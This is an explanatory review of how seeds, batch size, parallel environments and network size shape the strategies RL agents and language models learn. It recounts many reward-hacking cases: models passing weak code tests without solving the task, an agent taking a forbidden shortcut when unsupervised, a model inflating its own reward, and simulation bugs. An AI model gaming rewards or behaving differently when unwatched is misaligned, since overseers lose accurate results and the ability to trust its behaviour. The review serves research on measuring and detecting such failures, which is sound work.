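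D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary photographs, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones. A larger model, pretrained on far more images, showed the same pattern. Over 30 runs, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 on low-contrast ones.

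The paper's medical examples come closer to showing a difference in kind, rather than degree. Ten models for detecting eye disease differed only in the random starting weights of their final training stage. Two of them gave almost equally reliable probabilities on images from the camera types used in training, but not on images from a type neither had seen, so testing only on familiar cameras would have revealed little of the difference.

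D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the training data rewards the wrong solution. Their examples of structural failure include a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. A structural failure should appear in every run, whereas a failure caused by underspecification varies from seed to seed. The distinction also applies to reward hacking, although their experiments did not cover it. With most seeds, an agent should learn an exploit that is easy to sample and earns more reward than honest work. If an exploit and an honest strategy earn the same reward, the seed may determine which one the agent learns.

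Runs with similar accuracy can also differ widely simply because they learned little. *Persuasion Index* (2026) trained a small text classifier, RoBERTa, with ten seeds on each of several datasets. On one dataset, accuracy averaged about 51% with a standard deviation of 2 points, but recall (the share of positive examples the model identified) averaged 59% with a standard deviation of 26 points. With accuracy that low, the models may have learned little more than a tendency to answer yes or no, which varied by seed.

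Measuring differences in the kind of misbehaviour therefore takes more than one number. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in language models after narrow fine-tuning. Models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour sometimes had very different profiles. The study compared models and datasets, not seeds, but the same measurements would show whether two runs with different seeds but equal overall rates misbehave in the same way.

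### Sixty runs of a model that graded itself

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) provides a recent example of runs that differ in kind. It trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, with GRPO in 60 runs of 600 steps each. The 2,400 prompts mostly concerned the model itself, including its feelings and its views on AI risk, and each prompt appeared once. After each answer, the model received a follow-up question and named its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and GRPO used that number. In 30 runs, the follow-up question included a statement that the model was in training and could shape itself. In the other 30, it was only a request for a grade.

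All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but each ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed human-like feelings, and others wrote about bliss or love for the universe. One sounded like a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. The original model always identified itself as Qwen, made by Alibaba, but trained versions claimed to be various others, from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. One run learned to exploit its own grading by answering with "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10".

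The order of the prompts was fixed, so the differences within each group of 30 most likely came from the sampled answers and ratings. Each step used only 64 answers (16 for each of four prompts), so chance could have a large effect. The ratings were also a poor guide at first. When Zhong asked the untrained model to grade its answers, only 71 of 248 replies gave a single number, and 42 of those gave a 9. GRPO magnifies small differences in such ratings. If fifteen answers in a group receive a 9 and one receives an 8, the standard formula gives the 8 an advantage of −3.87, the same as if that answer had received a 0.

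Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and says that most of its design choices were not tested separately. Many of the trained models answered "yes" to almost any question, which is a problem for the claims about consciousness. Zhong therefore also reported results without those models.

Another reason not to generalise from these 60 runs is that the model was both the agent and the grader. If it drifted towards some persona during a run, it could also begin to reward that persona, so runs that began with the same rule for choosing rewards could end up with different rewards. A fixed external grader would remove this feedback loop, and the spread between seeds could be much smaller.

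Averaging over seeds can hide qualitative differences between runs. A 70% cheating rate could come from ten agents that each cheat on 70% of tasks, or from seven that always cheat and three that never do. A majority vote can hide differences too. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used one across three seeds to summarise the direction of a model's cognitive biases, which is reasonable for finding the typical direction but discards any seed that disagrees. Onset times also vary between seeds, so Deng and colleagues predict a distribution of them for each training recipe instead of a single step.

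### Separating the starting model from luck

Random rewards make the effects of chance easier to isolate. If a coin toss decides each reward, no strategy earns more than any other on average, so any lasting preference must come from luck or from how the model responds to updates. Language models still sometimes improve at mathematics when trained this way.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used this to compare two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 7B. The earlier one came from the end of pretraining, and the later one from after training on 5 billion more words and word fragments of more selective data. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers to arithmetic problems. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on each set, using the same random rewards and the same initial values for the newly added weights. Neither checkpoint generated new answers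 during training, so both received identical experience. They repeated each combination of checkpoint and answer set 16 times, with 500 updates per run.

| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Best final accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Mean gain without the best run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 | 0.4 |
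| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 | 11.7 |

The final column, calculated from the others, leaves the best run out of each average. It shows that the starting model can matter in two ways. On its own answers, the later checkpoint gained more even without its best run. On the earlier checkpoint's answers, a single run supplied more than 90% of the total gain. The starting model made a jump from 13.5% to 80% possible, but only one of the 16 sets of random draws produced it. If the true chance of such a jump is one in 16, an experiment with five seeds would miss it about 72% of the time.

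The split is sharper when the model generates new answers as it learns. Eight such runs from the later checkpoint, again with random rewards, gained 26.8 points on average and finished at an average accuracy of about 40%. Four of them finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged between 8% and 17%, close to the starting accuracy.

Informative rewards made runs much more consistent in whether they improved. When Mao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, scores in all four runs from the earlier checkpoint rose from 2.5% to between 61.5% and 90.5%. The final scores still differed by up to 29 points.

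The later checkpoint in the table also gained the most from random rewards among twelve checkpoints from the same phase of training. The mean effect across the twelve ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. A small change in the starting model can therefore alter the result as much as a change of seed. But Mao and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results do not show whether the starting model affects exploits as much.

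Some evidence suggests that the starting model influences misbehaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) examined models that misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow task. A model's internal activity on the test questions before this fine-tuning could predict its later alignment scores on those questions. The researchers also tried several learning schedules on one narrow task, looking for a better-aligned outcome with equal or lower training loss, but found no strong example. Because they searched on only one task, they may have missed better-aligned outcomes.

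The model that training starts from also depends on a random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used KL divergence to compare the predictions of language models pretrained from different seeds. The predictions became more alike early in training and then moved apart. Larger models later converged again, slowly, but smaller ones did not. If reinforcement learning follows a similar pattern, changing the network size would change the spread between seeds as well as the average result, so researchers would need to measure that spread at each size.

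## Do batch size and parallel data collection change what simulated agents learn?

Batch size and the number of parallel environments can greatly affect a simulated agent's score. It is less clear whether they affect the kind of strategy an agent learns, because most researchers who varied these settings recorded only the score. The main exception is a simulated hide-and-seek experiment, which related batch size to the stage of strategy the agents reached.

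### Adding environments usually means fewer updates

Suppose an engineer has a budget of 10 million environment steps and collects 128 steps from each environment before every update. With 128 environments, each batch contains 16,384 steps and the budget allows about 610 updates. With 1,024 environments, each batch contains 131,072 steps and the budget allows about 76. The agent with more environments learns from larger and more varied batches but gets an eighth as many updates. If the two agents learn different strategies, any of these differences could be the reason.

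The engineer can keep the number of updates the same, but only by changing something else:

| Setup | Environments × steps from each | Batch size | Total steps | Updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 128 × 128 | 16,384 | 10 million | 610 |
| More environments, same budget | 1,024 × 128 | 131,072 | 10 million | 76 |
| More environments, shorter stretches of play | 1,024 × 16 | 16,384 | 10 million | 610 |
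| More environments, larger budget | 1,024 × 128 | 131,072 | 80 million | 610 |

With shorter stretches, the agent sees less of what followed each action, so it relies more on its own estimates of future reward. A larger budget gives it eight times as much experience, which could change the result by itself.

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo et al., 2025) compares training with 64 and 256 environments under the same budget. The agents searched for a goal in a maze while seeing only the few squares in front of them. Those trained with 256 environments generally scored better over five seeds, although they had only about a quarter as many updates, so a shortage of updates can't explain the lower scores with 64. Tao and colleagues also tried several learning rates, which makes a badly chosen rate a less likely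 explanation. But the score depended only on how soon the agent reached the goal, so it doesn't show whether the two groups searched differently.

Mayor and colleagues removed the confound by shortening the stretches of play as they added environments. They compared their default of 8 environments for 128 steps with 128 environments for 8 steps, and the agents with more environments scored higher across ten Atari games. When they enlarged the batch instead, longer stretches and more environments both helped, but more environments helped more. They found the same tendency in simulated robotics and in two games with randomly generated levels.

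Mayor and colleagues also estimated how much of each game's range of situations the agents visited, and the agents with 128 environments covered more. Wider coverage could help an agent escape a poor local optimum or lead it to an exploit it would otherwise have missed. But coverage doesn't measure strategy, since an agent can visit many situations and do the same thing in all of them.

Some of the benefit of adding environments may come from changes in the network rather than from exploration. With more environments, fewer of the network's units became inactive during training, and its weights stayed smaller. Extra environments also offset the harm from training too much on the same data. Training on each batch eight times instead of four lowered scores, but doubling the number of environments fully restored them.

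These results bear only indirectly on the prediction that larger batches make runs with different seeds learn more similar strategies. In the simple model of competing strategies, the scatter depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. Mayor and colleagues found that the default learning rate generally remained best after they added environments, so their larger batches should have reduced the scatter. But they recorded scores and network properties and did not check whether agents from different seeds played the same way.

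### The critical batch size

At some point, making a batch larger stops being worthwhile. Each update follows an estimate of the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would improve performance fastest. Larger batches reduce the noise in this estimate, but once it is accurate, more experience barely improves it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, call the turning point the critical batch size. They predict it from a quantity called the gradient noise scale, which in its simplest form is

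$$B_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

Here *G* is the true gradient, and tr(Σ) is the variance of the gradient estimated from a single example, summed over all the weights. When the batch size *B* equals this ratio, the noise in the batch's gradient estimate is about as large as the true gradient.

The critical batch size also describes a trade-off between updates and experience. Let *S* be the number of updates needed to reach some level of performance, and *E* the amount of experience. *S*<sub>min</sub> is the fewest updates that could ever suffice, which requires enormous batches, and *E*<sub>min</sub> is the least experience that could suffice, which requires tiny ones. The trade-off that McCandlish and colleagues derived is equivalent to

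$$\frac{S}{S_{\min}} = 1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}, \qquad \frac{E}{E_{\min}} = 1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}$$

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum experience, *E*<sub>min</sub>. With a batch eight times larger, it takes 1.125 times the minimum number of updates but nine times the minimum experience. If the experience budget is three times *E*<sub>min</sub>, an agent trained with the larger batch will use up the budget before it reaches the target, and may look stuck.

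The critical batch size differs greatly between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues note that batches of several thousand steps work well in simple Atari games, while an agent for the complex team game Dota 2 used more than a million. The noise scale also rises during a run as the agent improves, so a batch that is wastefully large at first may be too small later. Across eight tasks, including Atari and Dota, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to within an order of magnitude.

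The smallest batches did worst in both the water maze and hide-and-seek experiments described below. The formula predicts instead that small batches should do at least as well as large ones if the budget counts environment steps, because shrinking the batch never increases the amount of experience needed.

The learning rate is one possible reason. The formula assumes that the engineer chooses the best step length for each batch size:

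$$\epsilon_{\text{opt}} = \frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}$$

where *B*<sub>noise</sub> is the noise scale and *ε*<sub>max</sub> is the best step when there is no noise. Suppose an engineer tunes the step at a batch size equal to the noise scale, which gives half of *ε*<sub>max</sub>, and then cuts the batch to a quarter without retuning. The best step is now a fifth of *ε*<sub>max</sub>, so the agent's steps are 2.5 times too long. In this model, steps more than twice the best length make performance worse on average. The exact numbers apply to plain gradient descent, and PPO limits how far each update can move the policy, but an untuned learning rate could still make small batches look worse than they are.

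Another possible reason is that a reinforcement-learning agent produces its own training data. A noisy update can make the policy worse, and the worse policy then collects less useful experience for the next update. The formula doesn't include this feedback.

### Smaller batches often help value-based agents

Larger batches are not better for every kind of agent. A value-based agent learns to predict how much reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest prediction. Many such agents store past steps in a replay memory, and their batch size is the number of stored steps they draw for each update. An engineer can change this number without changing how many updates the agent makes or how much new experience it collects, so these two factors don't confound comparisons between batch sizes as they usually do.

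Obando-Ceron, Bellemare and Castro (2023), in *Small batch deep reinforcement learning*, trained several value-based agents on Atari games with three seeds per setting. Smaller batches helped an agent called QR-DQN the most. Reducing its batch size from the default of 32 to 8 brought significant gains on 38 of 60 games. The average improvement was 98%, although a few games with very large gains can dominate such an average. On the 20 games used for most of the tests, the improvement was about 50% by a measure that ignores the most extreme results.

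Obando-Ceron and colleagues tried several learning rates with a batch of 32, and none matched the scores of the smaller batches, so the learning rate did not explain the gain. Of the four standard agents, only the original DQN did not improve with smaller batches. It was also the only one without multi-step returns, in which an agent learns from the rewards of several consecutive steps instead of one. When the researchers added multi-step returns to DQN, smaller batches helped it too.

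The noise from smaller batches may help these agents explore. Value-based agents usually take a random action now and then so that they keep trying new things. Obando-Ceron and colleagues phased out these random actions completely and tested QR-DQN on four games where rewards are hard to find. Smaller batches still tended to give better scores. In longer runs, scores levelled off with the larger batches but kept rising with the smaller ones.

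This could be because noisy updates help agents escape poor local optima, or because all the agents learn the same strategy and the small-batch agents keep refining it for longer. The researchers measured scores and properties of the networks, which aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Mayor and colleagues also found that adding parallel environments did little to help PQN, a value-based agent without a replay memory, so results from PPO may not apply to value-based methods.

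### Circling in the water maze

A real experiment produced an agent much like the circling one used earlier to illustrate a local optimum. It was based on the Morris water maze, a test in which a mouse swims in a pool of cloudy water until it finds a hidden platform. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a simple simulated version with a square arena. The agent can turn or move forward, and it sees the distance and colour of the walls in front of it. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the invisible platform and nothing otherwise. An attempt ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't found the platform.

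Liu and Borisyuk trained their agents with PPO for 3 million environment steps, generally using ten agents per condition. Each agent practised in 100 parallel copies of the maze. The number of copies stayed the same when they changed the batch size, so a larger batch meant a longer stretch of experience from each copy:

| Batch size | Steps from each copy | Updates | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
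| 800 | 8 | 3,750 | Generally missed the best policy |
| 1,600 | 16 | 1,875 | Generally missed the best policy |
| 3,200 | 32 | about 940 | Reached the best policy |
| 12,800 | 128 | about 230 | Reached it, but needed more steps than 3,200 |

The small-batch agents did worst despite having the most updates, so they did not fail for lack of updates. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that a small batch may contain no reward, which leaves the agent with nothing useful to learn from. A bad update then leads to worse data, which leads to more bad updates.

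The length of each stretch could matter too. A forward move covers 10 units and the arena is 300 units wide, so an agent can travel at most 80 units in eight steps. Few stretches would contain a whole journey to the platform. An experiment that collected eight steps from each of 400 copies would show whether the larger batch or the longer stretch caused the difference.

To identify strategies, the researchers drew each agent's path as an image and trained a classifier to sort the images into five types. A stuck agent barely moves. A circling agent loops at a fixed distance from the walls until it runs into the platform. The other three types of agent head straight for the platform, reach it after a few detours, or try the nearest corner first. The classifier was about 80% accurate overall and more than 90% accurate at separating the stuck and circling paths from the rest.

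In the version of the maze that the researchers studied most, the only landmark was a small poster on the north wall. Circling was common early in training, and some agents seemed to come to rely on it because it had brought them early success. But whether circling is a poor local optimum depends on the maze. Without the poster, all four walls looked identical, so the agent could not tell the corners apart and its only workable strategy was to go round and check each one.

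Liu and Borisyuk compared batch sizes only by how long agents took to reach the platform, and did not classify the strategies those agents learned. They did classify strategies across seven versions of the maze, and across various extra prediction tasks given to agents with a batch size of 1,600. Another group of ten agents had a batch size of 20,000 and learned nearly optimal strategies, but their networks also had 64 units in each layer instead of 16, so either change could have been responsible.

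The average time to reach the platform could have several explanations. Most small-batch agents may have circled, or a few may have got completely stuck while the rest went directly. Small-batch agents might also have learned the direct route but followed it badly because noisy updates kept disturbing the policy. If so, further training with a larger batch should quickly improve their score without changing their strategy. Running the existing classifier on agents trained with each batch size would resolve much of this uncertainty with little effort.

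The batch size of 1,600 did not always lead to circling. Some agents trained with this batch size also had an extra task, such as saying which wall they were facing or which quarter of the maze they were in. Most of these agents barely circled, even early in training.

### Batch size and the stages of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), a study by OpenAI researchers, provides the most direct link between batch size and strategy. Two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. Each team's improvements gave the other a new problem to solve, and the researchers identified six stages of strategy. At first, the seekers simply chased the hiders. The hiders then learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. In the fourth stage, called ramp defence, the hiders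 locked the ramps in place before the seekers could use them.

In the fifth stage, the seekers learned "box surfing", in which they stood on top of a box and moved it across the arena. This looks more like an exploit, because it depends on a quirk in how the simulation handles movement. In the last stage, the hiders learned to lock the boxes as well.

Batch size affected whether agents reached ramp defence and how long they took. Agents trained with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 chunks (10 steps each) never reached that stage. Agents with batches of 32,000 chunks did, and they needed only slightly more experience than those with larger batches. Above that size, larger batches mainly saved time. VentureBeat's *OpenAI and DeepMind teach AI to work as a team* reports that the default setup took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach ramp defence.

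Again, a shortage of updates is a poor explanation for the failure, because the budget was a number of episodes and agents with smaller batches had more updates. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* reports that the small-batch agents never reached the fourth stage, ramp defence, "in the allotted number of episodes", so small batches may only delay it. But an engineer who examined the agents at the end of the budget would have seen different strategies depending on the batch size.

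The test also ended at ramp defence, before box surfing, the most interesting stage for studying exploits. The results therefore do not show how batch size affects box surfing once agents reach that stage. A small-batch run that never reaches ramp defence may avoid box surfing only because its agents are less capable. When strategies emerge in a sequence like this, a configuration that improves learning can also enable agents to learn exploits.

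According to VentureBeat, increasing the network from 0.5 million to 5.8 million parameters also made learning 2.2 times as efficient in its use of experience. This is a difference in learning speed and does not show that larger networks learned different strategies.

### A scoring bug in one run out of three

In another experiment with Atari games, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) clearly identified exploits but did not test whether configuration affected them. Their paper, *Back to Basics*, used evolution strategies, a method that improves a network by trial and error without calculating a gradient from individual actions. Each update made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to the weights of each, and had every copy play one game. It then combined the 50 highest-scoring copies into a new network. The 798 games play much the same role as a batch collected in parallel.

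In Qbert, a game where the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, the method produced agents that scored in two unexpected ways. In one, the agent waited for an enemy to come close and then jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life but gained enough points to earn another, so it could keep repeating the trick. In the other, the agent completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million.

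Only one of three full-length runs with the basic form of evolution strategies scored high enough on average to show that it used the blinking-platform bug. It averaged 263,242, while the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. None of three runs with a different evolution strategy came close to the highest score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues identified the enemy-baiting trick by watching the agents play and did not report how many runs learned it.

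The three runs shared a configuration, so chance decided which of them found the bug. Three runs with one success are too few to estimate how often the exploit is found, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The runs differed even though each played 798 games per update, which suggests that even a large batch may not produce consistent outcomes when a strategy depends on a rare discovery.

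The poor local optima were more consistent. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent in most runs learned to dive to the bottom and fire left and right until it ran out of oxygen. In Enduro, a racing game, most agents accelerated down the middle of the road and bounced off other cars. Both strategies are easy to find and score far more than random play.

The number of copies that the procedure combines could plausibly affect whether agents learn rare exploits. The procedure ranks the copies by score and gives higher-ranked ones more weight. If a single copy finds the bug and ranks first, it contributes about 28% of the next update when the procedure combines the best 10 copies, 8% when it combines 50, and 1.5% when it combines 400. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tried all three numbers, among others, and found that the best choice varied by game. They compared the settings only by score, with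 three runs of each, which is too few to estimate how often each setting leads to a rare exploit.

Even the network that had learned to exploit the bug did not do so reliably. In 30 test games that differed only in a short random delay at the start, the network finished with a low score in 22. A test of only five games would have about a 21% chance of missing the exploit.

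## Do larger networks find different exploits?

A larger network can represent more complicated behaviour than a smaller one, so it might find exploits that the smaller one misses. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) carried out the first systematic test of this idea in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained simulated agents on nine flawed rewards, using networks of very different sizes. As the networks grew, true reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them. Later experiments on language models have produced less consistent results, and none fully separates the effect of size from the effect of settings that suit some sizes better than others.

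### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues used four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars among human drivers, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies. Most of the flawed rewards either gave one goal too little weight or measured the wrong thing. One reward in the driving task measured the right thing, but on only part of the road.

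| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall abrupt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Health costs count too little | No | – |
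| COVID | Political costs left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalty for jerky movement too small | No | – |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost to the patient | Yes | No |

The agents learned from the proxy alone, and the researchers measured the true reward separately. Each agent had an actor network, which chose actions, and a critic network of the same size, which estimated future reward. Depending on the task, the largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

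### From merging to parking

In one traffic task, self-driving cars join a busy highway from a ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged.

Suppose 19 cars are travelling at 25 metres per second and one is stopped on the ramp, waiting to join them. If it stays there, the average speed is 23.75. If it merges and everyone slows to 22, the average is 22. Leaving the car on the ramp indefinitely therefore gives a higher proxy reward. True reward dropped sharply at a particular network size because the agents switched strategies, so the change is a phase transition.

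In the COVID task, the agent could tighten, relax or keep the current restrictions each day. Agents with larger networks tightened them earlier, before intensive-care wards filled up, and so kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This strategy scored well on the proxy reward, which counted health and economic costs. The true reward also included political cost, and tight restrictions are unpopular when the public sees few signs of illness.

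Some people would call this good public policy, so it is a weaker example of an exploit than the parked car. The insulin task is similar, because few patients would describe the larger networks' treatment as cheating. It reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin and cost more overall, and the true reward was the patient's expected cost. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units.

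Riverraid provides counter-evidence. In a "pacifist" version of the game, the proxy rewarded agents for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks generally steered better, so they survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, which raised both rewards. Some agents found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation continued, which earned a high proxy reward. This is the most obvious software exploit in the study, but Pan and colleagues do not link it to network size.

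Larger networks can do harm even when the proxy usually agrees with the true reward. Pan and colleagues compared the two rewards across 30 rollouts from an early checkpoint and 30 from a trained one. The rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases where larger networks did harm. The only negative correlation was in the merging task with average speed as the proxy.

### Training time, finer control and better information

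Pan and colleagues also varied three other things that might make an agent more capable, including the number of training steps. They tested this in Riverraid with a true reward for surviving and flying smoothly, and a proxy that penalised jerky movement too little. Both rewards rose at first, but with more training the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell. Larger networks had not lowered the true reward with what appears to be the same flawed proxy, so more training and more parameters may affect exploits differently.

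The other two changes altered the task itself. In the traffic simulation, the researchers rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed number, then made that number smaller to give the agent finer control. The proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. In the COVID simulation, they increased random testing to give the agent better information about infections. The proxy reward again showed no clear change and the true reward tended to fall slightly, so monitoring only the proxy would not have revealed the decline in either simulation.

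Pan and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether a well-behaved small network could help detect a badly behaved large one. They chose a small or medium-sized agent with acceptable true reward as the trusted policy, and measured how differently it and another agent would act in the same situations. If a measure works, problematic agents should differ more from the trusted policy than acceptable agents do. Given random pairs of one problematic and one acceptable agent, guessing would order 50% of them correctly. One measure ordered 88.1% correctly in the COVID task but only 57.1% in the traffic task that counted speed near the merge. Another was correct for 88.9% in a task where traffic passed through a bottleneck, but 45.2% in the COVID task. Which measure worked therefore depended on the exploit, which an engineer would not know in advance.

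### Language models of different sizes

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found that larger models exploited weak programming tests much more often. They trained Qwen2.5 coding models with GRPO, using an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on these tests but less than 10% on the complete set. After the same amount of training, the hack rate was 8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 48% for the 7-billion model and 65% for the 14-billion model.

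Beigi and colleagues describe this pattern as threshold-like, but three model sizes are too few to establish a threshold. From 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, a little more than two doublings, the hack rate rose by about 18 percentage points per doubling. It rose by another 17 points when size doubled again from 7 to 14 billion. A steady rise with each doubling therefore fits these numbers very well.

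The researchers also showed the trained models some known hacks and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and why. The smallest model answered all three questions well for 10% of the hacks, compared with 62% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% for the 14-billion-parameter model. In the largest model, this ability became common about 40 steps before hacking did, so it was probably not just a by-product of practice at hacking. Larger models may therefore hack more because they understand the grader better. But the size comparison reports only overall hack rates, so it does not show whether models of different sizes tended to use different exploits. Model size also changed when cheating began in Deng and colleagues' programming exercises.

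Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found much less difference between model sizes. They made text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small environments designed in 2017 to test for unsafe behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four of the nine, using GRPO with the same settings for every size.

In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track, but it earns a proxy reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Models of every size learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the proxy reward reached about 22 and the true reward ended near 0, compared with about 50 for an agent that completes laps.

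In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut is penalized only when a supervisor is present, but the designers want the agent to always avoid it. Models of every size took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. The larger models earned more true reward. The two smallest earned close to 0, two of the three runs at 7 billion parameters earned about 10, and the 14-billion-parameter model earned about 25. Çağatan and Zhao write that the gap between proxy and true reward narrowed at 14 billion, but by their approximate figures it was about 15 points at both 7 and 14 billion.

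Island Navigation has no flaw in its reward, but most models still got stuck in a poor local optimum. They walked into the water, which ended the attempt quickly and avoided the small penalty for each further step. One of the three runs at 14 billion parameters learned to reach the goal instead, which could be an effect of size or a lucky seed.

The 14-billion-parameter runs on Boat Race and Absent Supervisor were expensive and stopped before they had fully converged. The shared settings could also have hidden an effect of model size. GRPO compared only four attempts at a time, so a strategy that a model used 1% of the time would appear in only about 4% of groups. A larger model might have tried a full lap slightly more often but still had little chance to learn from it. Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies, including prompts that encouraged exploration and a bonus for less predictable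 output. A small bonus did not remove the exploits, and one ten times larger made the models incoherent.

Open-ended questions allow subtler exploits. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions, with a rubric for each question that listed what a good answer should contain. A fairly weak AI grader, GPT-4o-mini, decided which items each answer satisfied. Three stronger models judged the same answers independently, but their judgments did not affect training. Every 25 updates, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited rubric items that all three judges rejected.

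Mahmoud and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, using the same settings. The independent judges scored the larger models' answers higher, but the share of rejected credits started near 39% for all three models and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. This measure covers only new credits, so the total amount of undeserved credit could still have differed between sizes. They also ran each configuration only once.

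Researchers sorted 53,447 rejected credits from four runs with the 7-billion-parameter model by type. In 36% of cases the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement, in 35% it gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a loosely related point. These proportions barely changed during training, and they were similar with a much stronger grader that made about a seventh as many of these errors. This suggests that the kind of exploit depended mostly on how AI graders fail. Sorting the credits from the 14- and 32-billion-parameter runs the same way would show whether the proportions change with model size.

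### Gradual odds can look like a sudden change

An apparent phase transition may come from having too few runs at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher with one run per size could mistake this for a fixed threshold.

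Suppose the chance that an agent learns to park on the ramp is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing network sizes. If a researcher trains one agent at each size, there is a 54% chance of seeing a single switch, with every agent below some size merging and every agent above it parking, even though the chance of parking rises steadily and has no threshold.

Pan and colleagues' benchmark contains 23 agents for the merging task, spread over the whole range of network sizes, and 10 to 16 for each other task. That is enough agents to show that larger networks parked more often, but not to estimate the chance of parking at each size. This matters for safety testing because networks below a true threshold would all be safe from that exploit, whereas if the odds change gradually with size, a small network might merge with one seed and park with another.

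Real thresholds can exist too. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, single-layer networks never succeeded on the longer numbers at any width. But the smallest networks that ever succeeded were well below the size at which most runs did.

Chance can also affect when a network learns something. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined checkpoints from language models of five sizes, with ten seeds each, and found that some abilities appeared suddenly and at random points in training. A small model that lacks an ability at the end of a run may therefore just need more training. Both studies concern useful skills learned in ordinary language-model training, so we don't yet know whether exploits follow the same pattern.

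### Could a small network have learned the same exploit?

The small networks in the merging task could probably represent the exploit of parking on the ramp. A car that always brakes will stay there, and even a tiny network can give the same output every time. Merging takes more skill than parking, yet the trusted agent did it acceptably with a single hidden layer of four units. The small networks probably failed to discover that parking increased their reward, or failed to reinforce it. Their critics were just as small and may have been unable to predict that holding back one car would speed up the others. Small networks might be unable to represent the COVID strategy, because acting before hospitals fill up requires recognizing early signs in the test results.

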